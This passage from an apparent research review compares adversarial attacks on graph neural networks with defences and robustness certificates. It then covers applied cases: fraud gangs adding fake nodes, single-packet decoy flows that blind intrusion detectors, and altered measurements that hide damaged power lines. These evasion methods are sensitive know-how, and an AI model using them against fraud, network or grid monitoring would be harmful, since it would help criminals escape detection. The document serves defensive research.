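An attack's rank on citation graphs is a poor guide to its rank on heterophilous graphs. With one edit on Squirrel, Nettack flips 1.87% of the GCN's predictions, while PR-BCD flips 69.87%. Nettack's average rank on undefended models worsens from 1.64 on the citation graphs to 5.48 on the Wikipedia graphs, while the simple rule's improves from 6.27 to 2.33. The choice of surrogate can't explain Nettack's failure, because FGA, PGD and PR-BCD also use a GCN as their surrogate.

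Squirrel also complicates the finding about well-connected nodes. Its pages have at least 40 links on average, yet one well-chosen edit is often enough to flip the GCN's prediction. Perhaps the GCN has little confidence in its prediction for any page there, because the neighbours are weak evidence of the label. Across all attacks and undefended models, one edit flips more predictions on the heterophilous graphs than on the citation graphs (34.0% against 27.8%), but five edits flip fewer (46.9% against 52.2%).

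Some of these results vary greatly between runs. The simple rule's 24.9% on Squirrel has a standard deviation of 33.1 points, so the rule must have done great damage in some runs and almost none in others. Sharma and colleagues tested TANDIS only on homophilous graphs, and the benchmark provides no basis for a confident guess about how it would do on graphs like Squirrel.

### Larger graphs

On OGB-arXiv, only SGA, PR-BCD and the simple rule finished within the limit of 120 hours, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store an entry for every pair of nodes, and 169,343 nodes make about 29 billion pairs. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to choose one edit for one target. SGA needed about half a second, because it ignores most of the graph, and it was also the most effective of the three:

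| Predictions flipped on OGB-arXiv (%) | GCN, 1 edit | GCN, 5 edits | GraphSAGE, 1 edit | GraphSAGE, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |

Ngo and colleagues used a single split here, so the results are less reliable than those for the smaller graphs. The results still show that size alone doesn't protect a graph, because an attacker can limit the search to the area near the target.

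TANDIS could probably handle a graph of this size once trained, but training is the bottleneck. According to Sharma and colleagues' formula, training time grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the size of the graph, so it would be at least 90 times longer on OGB-arXiv than on PubMed. If PubMed takes three hours, OGB-arXiv would take about eleven days, more than twice the benchmark's limit. Training on fewer targets could shorten this, but the effect on the quality of the edits is unknown.

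### Two sets of results for GF-Attack

The benchmark also helps with the mismatch between published results for GF-Attack. On PubMed, one edit per target lowered a GCN's accuracy by 9.9% in Chang and colleagues' tests and by 36.9% in Sharma and colleagues' tests. On Cora, the figures were 9.5% and 5.0%.

Both papers describe the victim's weights as fixed during the attack, so retraining shouldn't be the cause of either gap. Several other differences between the two set-ups could have contributed to the larger gap, on PubMed:

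- **Sampling.** Sharma and colleagues attacked only a tenth of the PubMed test set. That is still roughly a thousand papers per run, so chance should move the result by a point or two, not 27.
- **Balanced labels.** They removed test papers until all three labels were equally common. The rarest label covers about a fifth of PubMed, so balancing could multiply the measured damage by 1.6 or so at most. That would turn 9.9% into 16%.
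- **The victim model.** Their GCN was 86.2% accurate on PubMed before the attack, against 80.4% in the original paper. On Cora and CiteSeer the two papers' GCNs differ by only 1.4 points.
- **The code.** The running time they give for GF-Attack doesn't match the published algorithm, so their program may choose different links.

The benchmark makes the higher figure more credible because it shows that a well-trained GCN on PubMed can be that fragile. All six grey-box attacks flipped between 30% and 36% of a tuned GCN's predictions there with one edit, even though a fifth of the targets were the best-connected papers. It is still strange that GF-Attack, which doesn't use labels, would match those attacks on PubMed when it had less than a fifth of their success on Cora. The most likely causes are the victim model and the code, and running the original program on the TANDIS victims would distinguish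 between them.

Until someone does that, it is safer to compare attacks within a paper than across papers.

### Edits that change the right label

An adversarial edit is supposed to fool the model without changing the correct answer. A person can check that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can check a node's links by eye, and on a sparse graph a small number of allowed edits can replace all of them. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues asked how often the edits that researchers allow would change the correct label.

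They used synthetic graphs, for which one can calculate the right answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability $p = 0.63\%$ if they share a class and $q = 0.15\%$ if they don't, which gives each node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. The features of each class scatter around an average, and the two averages are $K$ standard deviations apart, so a larger $K$ makes the features more informative.

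The rule that generated the graph is known, so the best possible classifier is known too. It picks the more probable class given the links and features, and Gosch and colleagues treat its answer as the right label. Edits are adversarial only if they change the model's prediction but not this classifier's.

The effect of edits on the ideal classifier is easy to work out. Ignoring the slight evidence from absent links, the log-odds in favour of a node's original class are

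$$(s - o)\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + x$$

where $s$ is the number of links to that class, $o$ is the number of links to the other class and $x$ is the evidence from features. Each link counts for $\ln 4.2 \approx 1.44$. With $K = 1.5$, the features contribute about 1.1 on average, which is less than a single link.

A node with four links, all to its own class, starts with log-odds of about 6.9, or almost 1,000 to 1 in favour of that class. Five false links to the other class lower the log-odds to −0.3, which makes the other class more likely. Twenty edits lower them to about −21.8, whether the attacker adds 20 false links or deletes the four genuine ones and adds 16. The odds against the original label are then around three billion to one, so a model that still predicts it is contradicting overwhelming evidence.

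The next table gives the percentage of nodes whose right label changed when Gosch and colleagues linked them to nodes of the other class.

| Edits per node | $K=0.5$ | $K=1.5$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| As many as the node has links | 60.0 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
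| Two more than that | 100 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Accuracy from features alone* | *59.0* | *76.5* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

This objection clearly applies to the TANDIS results for both 20 and five edits, since an average Cora paper has only four links. The number of measured errors it explains depends on which links TANDIS adds. If the attacker keeps the four genuine links and spreads 20 false ones evenly across Cora's seven subjects, each subject gains about three, and the original subject still has the most support. If the attacker deletes the genuine links and adds 16 to papers on one other subject, the data strongly support that subject. Sharma and colleagues don't report the subjects of the new neighbours, so the share of errors of each kind is unknown.

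How much the objection proves also depends on what "the right label" means. A paper on genetic algorithms doesn't become a paper on probabilistic methods when somebody corrupts the database, and a fraudster with 16 new honest contacts is still a fraudster. The operator suffers the error whether or not an ideal classifier would also make it. But if even the ideal classifier would be wrong, a better GNN won't help, and the operator has to protect the links or find other evidence.

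### One edit at a time

The strongest reply comes from single edits. Across all values of $K$ that Gosch and colleagues tried, one edit changed the right label for between 0.2% and 14.3% of nodes. TANDIS's one-edit drops are above that range for the GCN on all three citation graphs and for GAT on PubMed (20.9%), so at least part of that damage comes from a real weakness in the models.

The other 11 of the 15 one-edit results for node classification are below 14.3%, so this comparison can't rule out that they come from edits that changed the right answer. But 14.3% is the highest limit and applies when features are almost useless, which the words in a paper are not. With $K = 1.5$ the limit is 6.8%, and 11 of the 15 results exceed it. TANDIS also chooses its edits without labels, so it should change the right answer less often than edits aimed at the other class would. However, the synthetic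 graphs imitate Cora, and one edit matters more on CiteSeer, where papers have fewer links.

Gosch and colleagues also found the opposite fault, which they call over-robustness: a model keeps its prediction after the right label has changed. With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's number of links, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness. On Cora-ML, they linked papers to others that had similar features but a different subject. For the median paper with a single link, the prediction stayed the same through more than ten such edits. A model that keeps its predictions through 20 edits is therefore not necessarily good, nor is GraphSAGE necessarily good because its losses to TANDIS are relatively small.

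Attacks on a whole graph can have the same problem on a larger scale. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a budget of 5% of the links in Cora-ML allows 798 edits, while an average node has 5.68 links. Unless the rules also limit the edits per node, an attacker can completely rewire many neighbourhoods. STACK's budget of 10% is open to this criticism, but Structack largely avoids it because it gives each chosen node just one false link.

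### Victims that have already seen the clean graph

The same paper on adversarial training identifies a flaw in the usual test of evasion attacks. In the transductive setting, the model trains on the whole graph, including the test nodes and their genuine links but not the test nodes' labels. The attacker then edits that graph, so it differs from the training graph only by those edits, and the researchers measure how many test nodes the model gets wrong.

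Gosch and colleagues show that a model can beat this test by memorizing the training graph. Their procedure stores that graph and swaps it back in whenever someone submits an edited version. They prove that this makes any GNN perfectly robust with no loss of accuracy. Such a model would be useless on a growing graph, because it would also ignore every genuine new link.

Earlier work had reported that adversarial training, which means training on attacked graphs, makes GNNs more robust. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from an extra step called self-training. In this step, a first model labels the test nodes on the clean graph and a second model trains on those labels, so the second model has in effect seen the answers before the test. In one experiment, a flexible GNN trained this way kept almost constant accuracy under severe attack because it had learned to ignore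 the links and recall a label for each set of features. Gosch and colleagues address this problem by using the inductive setting, which leaves the test nodes out of the training graph.

Sharma and colleagues tested transductively, as did Ngo and colleagues, so their models had seen the clean graph during training. Any bias from this would make attacks look weaker than they are, but for ordinary GNNs it is probably small. In *EvA*'s transductive tests on Cora-ML, the accuracy of a GCN still fell from about 79% to 57% as the budget of PR-BCD rose from 1% to 20% of the links. The main worry is about models with a defence, whose apparent strength may come from memory of the clean graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that tests of defences were too optimistic because the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

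The transductive test is also unrealistic for an evasion attack like TANDIS. An operator whose graph never changes could keep a clean copy and reject all edits. Evasion is a danger on networks where genuine links arrive constantly and false ones can go unnoticed, so a fair test would attack nodes that joined after training.

### No replication of TANDIS so far

No independent group appears to have re-run TANDIS. Later publications cite the original numbers. For example, the 2024 survey *Graph Neural Networks for Next-Generation-IoT* repeats the claim that the attack is about 1,000 times faster than its rivals and up to 50% more effective, but adds no new experiments.

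Replication is practical because Sharma, Verma and colleagues have published their code and training took them at most three hours per graph. A useful replication would tune the victim models, repeat the attack over several splits and report the results by number of links. It would also include the simple rule and the deletion of all the target's links as baselines, and record the subjects of the new neighbours. The one-edit results on PubMed should be tested first, because they are the largest one-edit drops in the TANDIS paper and fit worst with earlier measurements.

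## Defences, detection and guarantees

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020), the only defended model in the TANDIS experiments, reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes. It builds on earlier findings that the most damaging attacks join nodes with different features and labels. A homophilous graph has few genuine links of this kind, so giving them less weight should lower accuracy only slightly.

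### How GNNGuard weights links

GNNGuard is an add-on for an existing GNN. It takes four steps in each layer:

1. For every link, compute the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of the two nodes' current vectors. In the first layer these are the raw features, so two papers with no words in common have a similarity of 0.
2. Turn the similarities into weights, where $n$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ with a similarity other than zero:

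$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

3. Feed the link's weights in both directions, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, into a small learned function, and cut the link if the output is below a threshold.
4. Average the result with the weights from the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change abruptly from one layer to the next.

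Suppose a paper has four genuine neighbours with a similarity of 0.3 each, and an attacker adds a false one with a similarity of 0.05. Each genuine neighbour gets a weight of 0.20, the paper itself 0.17 and the false neighbour 0.03. In a GCN, the false neighbour would get about 0.17. Step 3 may then cut the link.

The weights are relative, so a false neighbour's weight depends on which other neighbours remain. If the attacker also deletes the four genuine links, the false neighbour is the only one left and its weight rises to 0.5, however dissimilar it is, unless step 3 catches it. GNNGuard also cannot restore deleted links.

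Zhang and Zitnik designed GNNGuard to defend against poisoning. They attacked 40 nodes with Nettack, allowed as many edits for each target as it had links, and retrained the model each time. On Cora, a GCN classified 25.0% of the targets correctly without GNNGuard and 70.5% with it. On CiteSeer, the figures were 17.5% and 72.0%. They conclude that GNNGuard restores accuracy to roughly its level without an attack, which they give as 82.6% on Cora and 72.1% on CiteSeer.

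That comparison overstates GNNGuard's protection. All 40 targets were nodes the model had classified correctly, so accuracy on them should have been close to 100% before the attack. The lower figures reported for no attack look like accuracy on all test nodes. On CiteSeer, one defended model scores 84.5% under a milder attack and 72.5% with no attack, which makes little sense if both figures describe the same nodes. If the no-attack figures do cover all test nodes, the attack still caused the model with GNNGuard to misclassify about three in ten targets.

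### Conflicting results on GNNGuard

Sharma and colleagues found that TANDIS reduced link prediction accuracy more for models defended with GNNGuard than for undefended models. They call this unexpected and suggest that defences against poisoning might not work against evasion. Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard was the best defence in their benchmark on citation graphs. With one edit per target, their seven attacks made it misclassify an average of 5.01% of targets under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning, compared with about 19% for the next-best defences.

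The two papers disagree less on node classification than the table suggests, because it compares relative accuracy drops for TANDIS with average misclassification rates in the benchmark. Both measures are for one edit under evasion.

| One edit, node classification (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, seven benchmark attacks | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| GNNGuard, seven benchmark attacks | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
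| GCN, TANDIS | 19.2 | 33.2 | 41.6 |
| GNNGuard, TANDIS | 12.6 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

Compared with a GCN, GNNGuard reduces the damage by 72% to 88% in the benchmark and by 34% to 77% against TANDIS. However, GraphSAGE without a defence withstood TANDIS about as well. Averaged over all budgets on Cora and CiteSeer, GNNGuard lost 24.3% of its accuracy to TANDIS, while undefended GraphSAGE lost 23.3% and the GCN lost 45.1%.

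In the benchmark, GNNGuard did slightly better under evasion than under poisoning, which counts against the explanation suggested by Sharma and colleagues, that it works only against poisoning.

The task is a more likely cause. Ngo and colleagues tested only node classification, and so did Zhang and Zitnik, although they describe GNNGuard as suitable for link prediction too. A classifier that gives a paper's links less weight can still use the paper's words. A link predictor presumably depends more on the paper's place in the graph, which is harder to infer once links are cut. This is a guess, and testing it would require running the benchmark's attacks on link prediction.

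The choice of attack may also matter. Six of the seven benchmark attacks look for the edits that most mislead an undefended surrogate. These tend to be links between very different nodes, which GNNGuard is good at discounting. TANDIS doesn't look for dissimilar nodes, so GNNGuard may discount fewer of its links. On PubMed, the benchmark's simple rule, which like TANDIS uses no labels, did the least damage of the seven attacks to the GCN (10.9%) but the most to GNNGuard (6.5%). The GNNGuard figure has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so this is only weak evidence.

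The two measures are nearly the same for node classification, so the difference between them can't explain much of the gap there. But the benchmark's measure can mislead on heterophilous graphs. It counts how many correct predictions flip, and editing links can't flip the predictions of a model that ignores them. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every link because linked pages there have dissimilar features. Its misclassification rate was therefore 0.00% for every attack and budget, which looks perfect but only reflects the missing links. On Squirrel, the other heterophilous graph, the rate for one edit was 31.4%.

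Zhang and Zitnik anticipated the problem with heterophily. For heterophilous graphs, they replaced feature similarity with similarity in the nodes' structural roles, such as how many triangles a node belongs to. On synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, whose labels depended on these same roles, this raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%. An operator of a real network would have to know in advance in what way genuinely linked nodes are similar.

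### Attacks designed against a known defence

The benchmark's attackers mostly planned their edits on an undefended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven, including GNNGuard, before running any experiments, and tried to break each one with adaptive attacks. Their attackers also knew the model, its weights and the data.

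The attack method depends on the defence. If a defence deletes links between nodes whose features differ too much, the attacker considers only links that pass the filter. If a step in the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker plans the edits with a smoother substitute for that step and then tests them on the real defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, which filters links by feature similarity. They needed about three days for SVD-GCN, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix.

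Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the part above the accuracy of a network that ignores links, because below that accuracy the operator would do better to discard the graph. By this measure, the adaptive attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks made for an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, even though the researchers had first tuned each defence to be as robust as possible. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links.

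Deleting links was disproportionately useful to the attacker against GNNGuard. This is consistent with the defence's design, which can give less weight to false links but can't restore deleted ones.

Ngo and colleagues also ran one of their attacks, PR-BCD, directly on the defended models, and found only marginal differences from the version planned on a GCN. This is compatible with the result from Mujkanovic and colleagues, who built a new attack for each defence, whereas Ngo and colleagues aimed a standard attack at each. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that the standard approach can be weak.

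A strict black-box attacker can't tailor an attack to the defence, because they don't know which defence is in place or whether there is one. GNNGuard might therefore stop most of TANDIS's edits and still fail against a former employee who knows how the system works. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that attacks without knowledge of the defence matter, because real attackers are unlikely to know everything.

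An attacker who doesn't know the model's defence can still guess it, because defences like GNNGuard are public. A cautious attacker could favour deleting links, and add them only to nodes with features similar to the target's. Both precautions need only the links and features that TANDIS already uses. They would probably weaken the attack against an undefended model, and it would be useful to know by how much.

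Adversarial training takes a different approach. In each round, an attack edits the training graph to increase the model's loss, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the edited graph:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{G'}\; L(\theta, G')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ is its loss and $G'$ is any graph within the attacker's budget. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the robustness reported for this method came from the model having seen the clean graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues didn't test the method, and neither did Ngo and colleagues, who explain that it needs a clean graph to start from, which an operator may not have after a poisoning attack. This objection doesn't apply to an evasion attack like TANDIS.

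### Can an operator spot the edits?

Sharma and colleagues ranked the possible edits on Cora by distortion, partly to find ways of detecting the attack. They compared this ranking with rankings by each of eight properties, such as how many links the paper at the other end has, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Property | Correlation with distortion |
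|---|---|
| Clustering (how many of the other paper's neighbours are linked to each other) | +0.25 |
| Similarity of the two papers' words | −0.20 |
| Number of links of the other paper | −0.15 |
| How often the other paper is within two hops of other nodes | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Four measures of change in the target's community | 0.01 to 0.03 (not significant) |

Because the correlations are weak or absent, they conclude that the attack may be hard to detect. Clustering, the strongest of these clues, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in rank. The correlation for word similarity has a spread of ±0.196, almost as large as the correlation itself, so the clue may be good for some targets and useless for others. (The spreads for the other two significant properties are below 0.01, so this one could also be a misprint.)

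The study can't establish that conclusion because Sharma and colleagues did not run a detector. A correlation over all 2,707 possible links describes the typical link, but an attacker uses only the few ranked highest, and these might stand out. A detector could also combine several weak clues or use information that Cora lacks, such as the date each link appeared.

The result for communities is weaker still. Sharma and colleagues define a target's community as its 50 nearest nodes in the embedding, and compare a property of that community, such as the share of its links that lead outside, before and after the edit. If an edit moves the target from one close-knit community to another, the difference is near zero. A lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that the target stayed in its community, and an operator who checked which community each node belonged to might notice the move.

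GNNGuard works as a crude detector because it looks for links between papers with dissimilar features. A single TANDIS edit did a third to three quarters less damage to GNNGuard than to a GCN. At least some of the false links therefore seem recognisable, although other differences between the models could explain part of the improvement.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in practice. Suppose a detector catches all five false links at one Cora paper but also flags 1% of the dataset's 5,429 genuine links. The operator would then have about 54 false alarms to check along with the five false links. Checking only recent links would help on a growing network, as long as the attacker added links instead of deleting them.

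### Certificates

A robustness certificate is a proof that no set of edits within a stated budget will change a particular prediction. It holds whatever the attacker knows, so it covers TANDIS, adaptive attacks and any attack invented later. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that these certificates are sound but not complete, so a prediction without one isn't necessarily vulnerable.

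Randomised smoothing can certify any GNN, because it uses only the model's answers. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted it to graphs:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each existing link with probability $p_-$ and adding each absent link with probability $p_+$.
2. Run the GNN on the copy and record its prediction for the node.
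3. Repeat thousands of times. The label with the most votes is the smoothed model's prediction.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on that label's true share of the vote, since a finite sample might be lucky.
5. Work out how low this share could fall if an attacker added up to $r_a$ links and deleted up to $r_d$ anywhere in the graph. If it stays above one half, the prediction is certified.

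Earlier methods deleted existing links and added new ones with the same probability, which doesn't work on sparse graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a probability of 1% would give each paper in Cora-ML about 28 random links, compared with an average of six real ones. With separate probabilities, the operator can delete many links and add very few.

Step 5 is simple for one added link. In noisy copies of the original graph, this link is absent with probability $1-p_+$. In copies of the attacked graph, it is absent only if the noise deletes it, which has probability $p_-$. The worst possible model gives the right answer only when the link is absent, so the vote could fall from $p$ to

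$$p' = p\,\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}$$

as long as $p$ is no greater than $1-p_+$. If $p_-$ is 0.6 and $p_+$ is 0.0001, a vote of 95% could fall to 57% but no lower, which is enough for a certificate. Larger budgets follow the same logic, with one case for each possible number of edited links that the noise flips. The next table gives the vote an operator would need with $p_+ = 0.0001$.

| Attacker's edits | Vote needed, $p_- = 0.6$ | Vote needed, $p_- = 0.8$ |
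|---|---|---|
| 1 added link | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| 2 added links | 99.99% | 78.1% |
| 3 added links | 99.99% | 97.6% |
| 1 deleted link | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 deleted links | 96.1% | 83.6% |
| 10 deleted links | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With $p_- = 0.6$, a unanimous vote from 10,000 copies wouldn't certify a prediction against two added links, because the 95% confidence lower bound on the winning class's probability would be about 99.97%, which is too low. Stronger noise allows larger budgets but deletes more of the links the model uses. A Cora paper with four links keeps 1.6 of them on average when $p_- = 0.6$ and 0.8 when $p_- = 0.8$. With so few links left, the model depends mostly on the paper's words, and Kipf and Welling's network that used words alone was 26 percentage points less accurate than their GCN.

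Added links are less of a problem for an operator who can refuse to answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the operator receives the graph after the attack, so the certificate must cover the changes that would turn the edited graph back into the clean one. If the attacker has added two links, the operator needs a certificate against two deletions, which takes a vote of only 82% with $p_- = 0.6$. The attacker can still push the vote below that level, but the operator then knows not to rely on the prediction. By the same reasoning, deletions become harder to guard against than additions.

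Certificates also require a lot of computing. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), which studies GNNs that use a language model to process node text, computes its certificates from 10,000 noisy graphs at 95% confidence. A GNN normally classifies every node in one run, so the same runs can cover the whole graph, but the operator has to repeat them when the graph changes. Its certificates apply to graphs that an attacker has already poisoned, so they can show that further edits would not change a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

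Zargarbashi and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 2,000 runs per image, they certified 70.1% of predictions against very small changes, and 56.1% of all images had a prediction that was both certified and correct. They then trained a substitute for the certificate, which reduced the total to 51 runs per image and certified 56.1% of predictions, whether or not they were correct.

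The method that needs less computation guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of inputs will be approved even though an attacker has changed the prediction. That may be good enough for an operator who cares about overall accuracy, but it offers less protection against a targeted attack, because the attacker may be able to choose a target among the 5%.

A robustness certificate for a large edit budget isn't always desirable on a sparse graph, because edits that replace most of a node's links can change the correct answer.

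## Evidence from fraud detection, network security and other applied settings

Evidence from outside citation graphs could come from simulated attacks on real data, simulations limited to what an attacker could physically do, or incidents in deployed systems. The applied studies discussed here are all simulations, so they can show that a type of system is vulnerable but not how often attackers exploit it.

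None of these studies uses TANDIS either, and in all of them the attacker knows the task. This is realistic, because a fraudster would already know what a fraud detector predicts. The studies therefore mostly test whether hiding the model helps.

### Fraud gangs that add fake nodes

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add fake nodes around their members to make a fraud detector classify the whole gang as honest. A gang is a group of fraudulent nodes with something in common, such as fake news articles that the same user tweeted. The attack, MonTi, targets a detector that has already been trained and chooses the features and links of all the fake nodes at once.

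The three graphs come from real data: 16,488 news articles, 45,900 Yelp reviews and 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed insurer. The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels, and trains a GCN as a surrogate without knowing which detector is in use. Choi and colleagues call this black-box, but it is grey-box under Xu and colleagues' scheme because the attacker sees labels. The attack targets three GNNs built for fraud detection, which account for fraudsters linking themselves to honest nodes. The table shows the percentage of gang members that each detector missed before and after the attack.

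| Graph | Average fake nodes / links per attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 52 / 2,356 | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 25 / 2,120 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| Insurance claims | 19 / 130 | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

Hiding the detector did little for CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on the news articles and reviews. On the insurance claims, the attack hid only 2 to 12 more gang members in every hundred. The specialised design seems to matter a good deal there, because MonTi hid 99.5% of gang members from an ordinary GCN and all of them from a GAT. (In those two tests the surrogate was of the same type as the victim.)

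Knowing the type of detector did not always help the attacker. On the insurance claims, GAGA missed 35.0% of gang members with a GAGA surrogate and 27.3% with a GCN surrogate. But on the Yelp reviews, CARE-GNN missed 31.9% with a matching surrogate and 55.6% with a GCN. Perhaps the simpler model gives the attack a clearer signal.

The budgets are large. Each fake article has about 45 links, and each link means that several users tweeted both articles, so a gang would need many active accounts. Smaller attacks also had some effect. When a gang and its direct neighbours total ten nodes or fewer, the budget formula allows only one fake article, which raised the share that GAGA missed from 16.4% to 28.0%. For gangs with more than 1,000 such nodes, the share rose from 28.7% to 56.1%. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are the greater threat, but these gangs also had at least 50 fake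 articles each, so the comparison can't separate the effect of gang size from that of attack size.

MonTi can also give a fake article any feature values within the range found in the graph, even if no real article would have that combination. When Choi and colleagues instead copied features from randomly chosen real articles, GAGA missed 25.7% of gang members, not far above the 21.7% it missed with no attack. CARE-GNN still missed 78.2%. A real gang would choose carefully which features to copy and might do better than random copying, but it would have less freedom than MonTi to set feature values.

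### Intrusion detection with valid traffic

A GNN-based intrusion detector turns records of network traffic into a graph. Each record, called a flow, summarises a connection between two endpoints, including its duration and the number of bytes transferred. In one common design, the endpoints are nodes, the flows are links, and the model labels each flow as benign or malicious.

In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) worked out which edits an intruder could make to a graph of network traffic. Someone who controls a machine inside the network can add a link by sending a single packet, which creates a flow record. Deleting a link would require access to the equipment that records the traffic, which operators usually protect well. Faking the sender's address could add links elsewhere, but Venturi and colleagues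 excluded this from their tests because many networks block it.

In the paper's most damaging attack, every compromised endpoint sends a few ordinary-looking flows to random destinations, without any optimisation. The intruder knows some of the network's addresses and assumes that a GNN monitors it, but does not have the model's parameters or training data and never uses its outputs. This is close to the strict black-box setting, and the intruder needs to see much less of the graph than a TANDIS attacker does.

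The tests used recorded traffic from five botnets and eight kinds of attack on networks of connected devices. Without tampering, a detector called E-GraphSAGE found on average 93% of the malicious flows in the botnet data and 97% in the device data. Adding one flow from each compromised endpoint made it miss most of the botnets' flows. LineGraphSAGE, which treats flows as nodes and links those that share an endpoint, was more robust, but it usually found fewer than half of the botnets' flows when the intruder added more than five flows per endpoint.

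The attack that Venturi and colleagues describe as setting up "a single new communication" adds one communication per compromised endpoint. An endpoint is a combination of an address and a port, so one machine can have thousands. The test data for the Menti botnet contains 201 compromised endpoints and 204 malicious flows. The intruder therefore sends about as many decoys as malicious flows, but this adds little traffic because each decoy is a single packet.

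Judging from these numbers, a typical Menti endpoint probably has only one or two flows, so one decoy changes a large part of its neighbourhood. This may be why the attack works so well. But adding up to 20 decoys per endpoint did not affect the detector for denial-of-service attacks. Venturi and colleagues suggest that this is because the data contain only 202 compromised endpoints, but Menti has one fewer and its detector failed. A better explanation may be that each of the 202 endpoints has about 23 malicious flows, so a few decoys matter less. If so, an operator might weaken the attack by treating each machine as one node, though Venturi and colleagues did not test this.

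Training on altered traffic can also help. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) first trained E-GraphSAGE on clean traffic, then continued training with added copies of benign flows that they had moved to endpoints with very few links. Under the decoy attack, the average share of Menti flows detected rose from 2.7% to 92.6%. Since the ordinary model averaged only 2.7%, one decoy per endpoint must have cut its detection from 100% to less than 14%. Performance on clean traffic stayed about the same.

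The hardened detectors did best on Menti, but none of them found every malicious flow. The defence also trains on edits that closely resemble the attack, so it may work less well against an intruder who knows about it and chooses different decoys.

### Power grids

In a graph of a power grid, the nodes are buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect, and the links are transmission lines. Attacks on GNNs in this setting mostly change the measurements at the nodes, because an attacker can't easily add a transmission line.

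Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HKD-ACPA*, simulated an attacker who damages power lines in one area of a grid and tries to stop the control centre's detector from locating them. The attacker blocks measurements from that area and alters a few just outside it. The attacker never queries the detector or sees its architecture, but knows the local layout of the grid and trains a surrogate model on intercepted past outputs of the detector. This setting is less strictly black-box than the TANDIS experiments, because the intercepted outputs give the attacker much of what queries would.

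They tested the attack on two standard model grids and let it alter at most nine measurements, each by up to 25%. The detector's F1 score (1 would mean no missed lines and no false alarms) fell from 0.77 to 0.52 on the 30-bus grid and from 0.75 to 0.63 on the 118-bus grid. Random changes lowered it only to 0.72 and 0.71, respectively. In eight of ten comparisons, the attack also did more damage than two methods that query the detector while selecting changes. Blocking queries would therefore have helped the operator little. Ren and colleagues recommend encrypting the detector's outputs, which would deprive the attacker of training data.

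Even before the attack altered the measurements, the detector found every damaged line in only 258 of 1,000 test cases on the 30-bus grid. The attack then hid at least one damaged line in 74% of those 258 cases.

In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) tested a GNN that predicts voltages on a 14-bus power grid. The attacker knows the model completely, so the results don't show whether keeping the model secret would protect it. Parker searched for generator settings at which the model predicts an acceptable voltage, at least 94% of the nominal value, while the true voltage is 90% or less. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing one or two settings. All the settings were within their normal limits, so such errors could conceivably happen without an attacker.

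### What access an attacker needs

The main difference between the applied studies and the citation-graph experiments is which links an attacker can see and change. The table below describes typical systems, though details vary between operators.

| Graph | Who sees the links | Who can add them | Who can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
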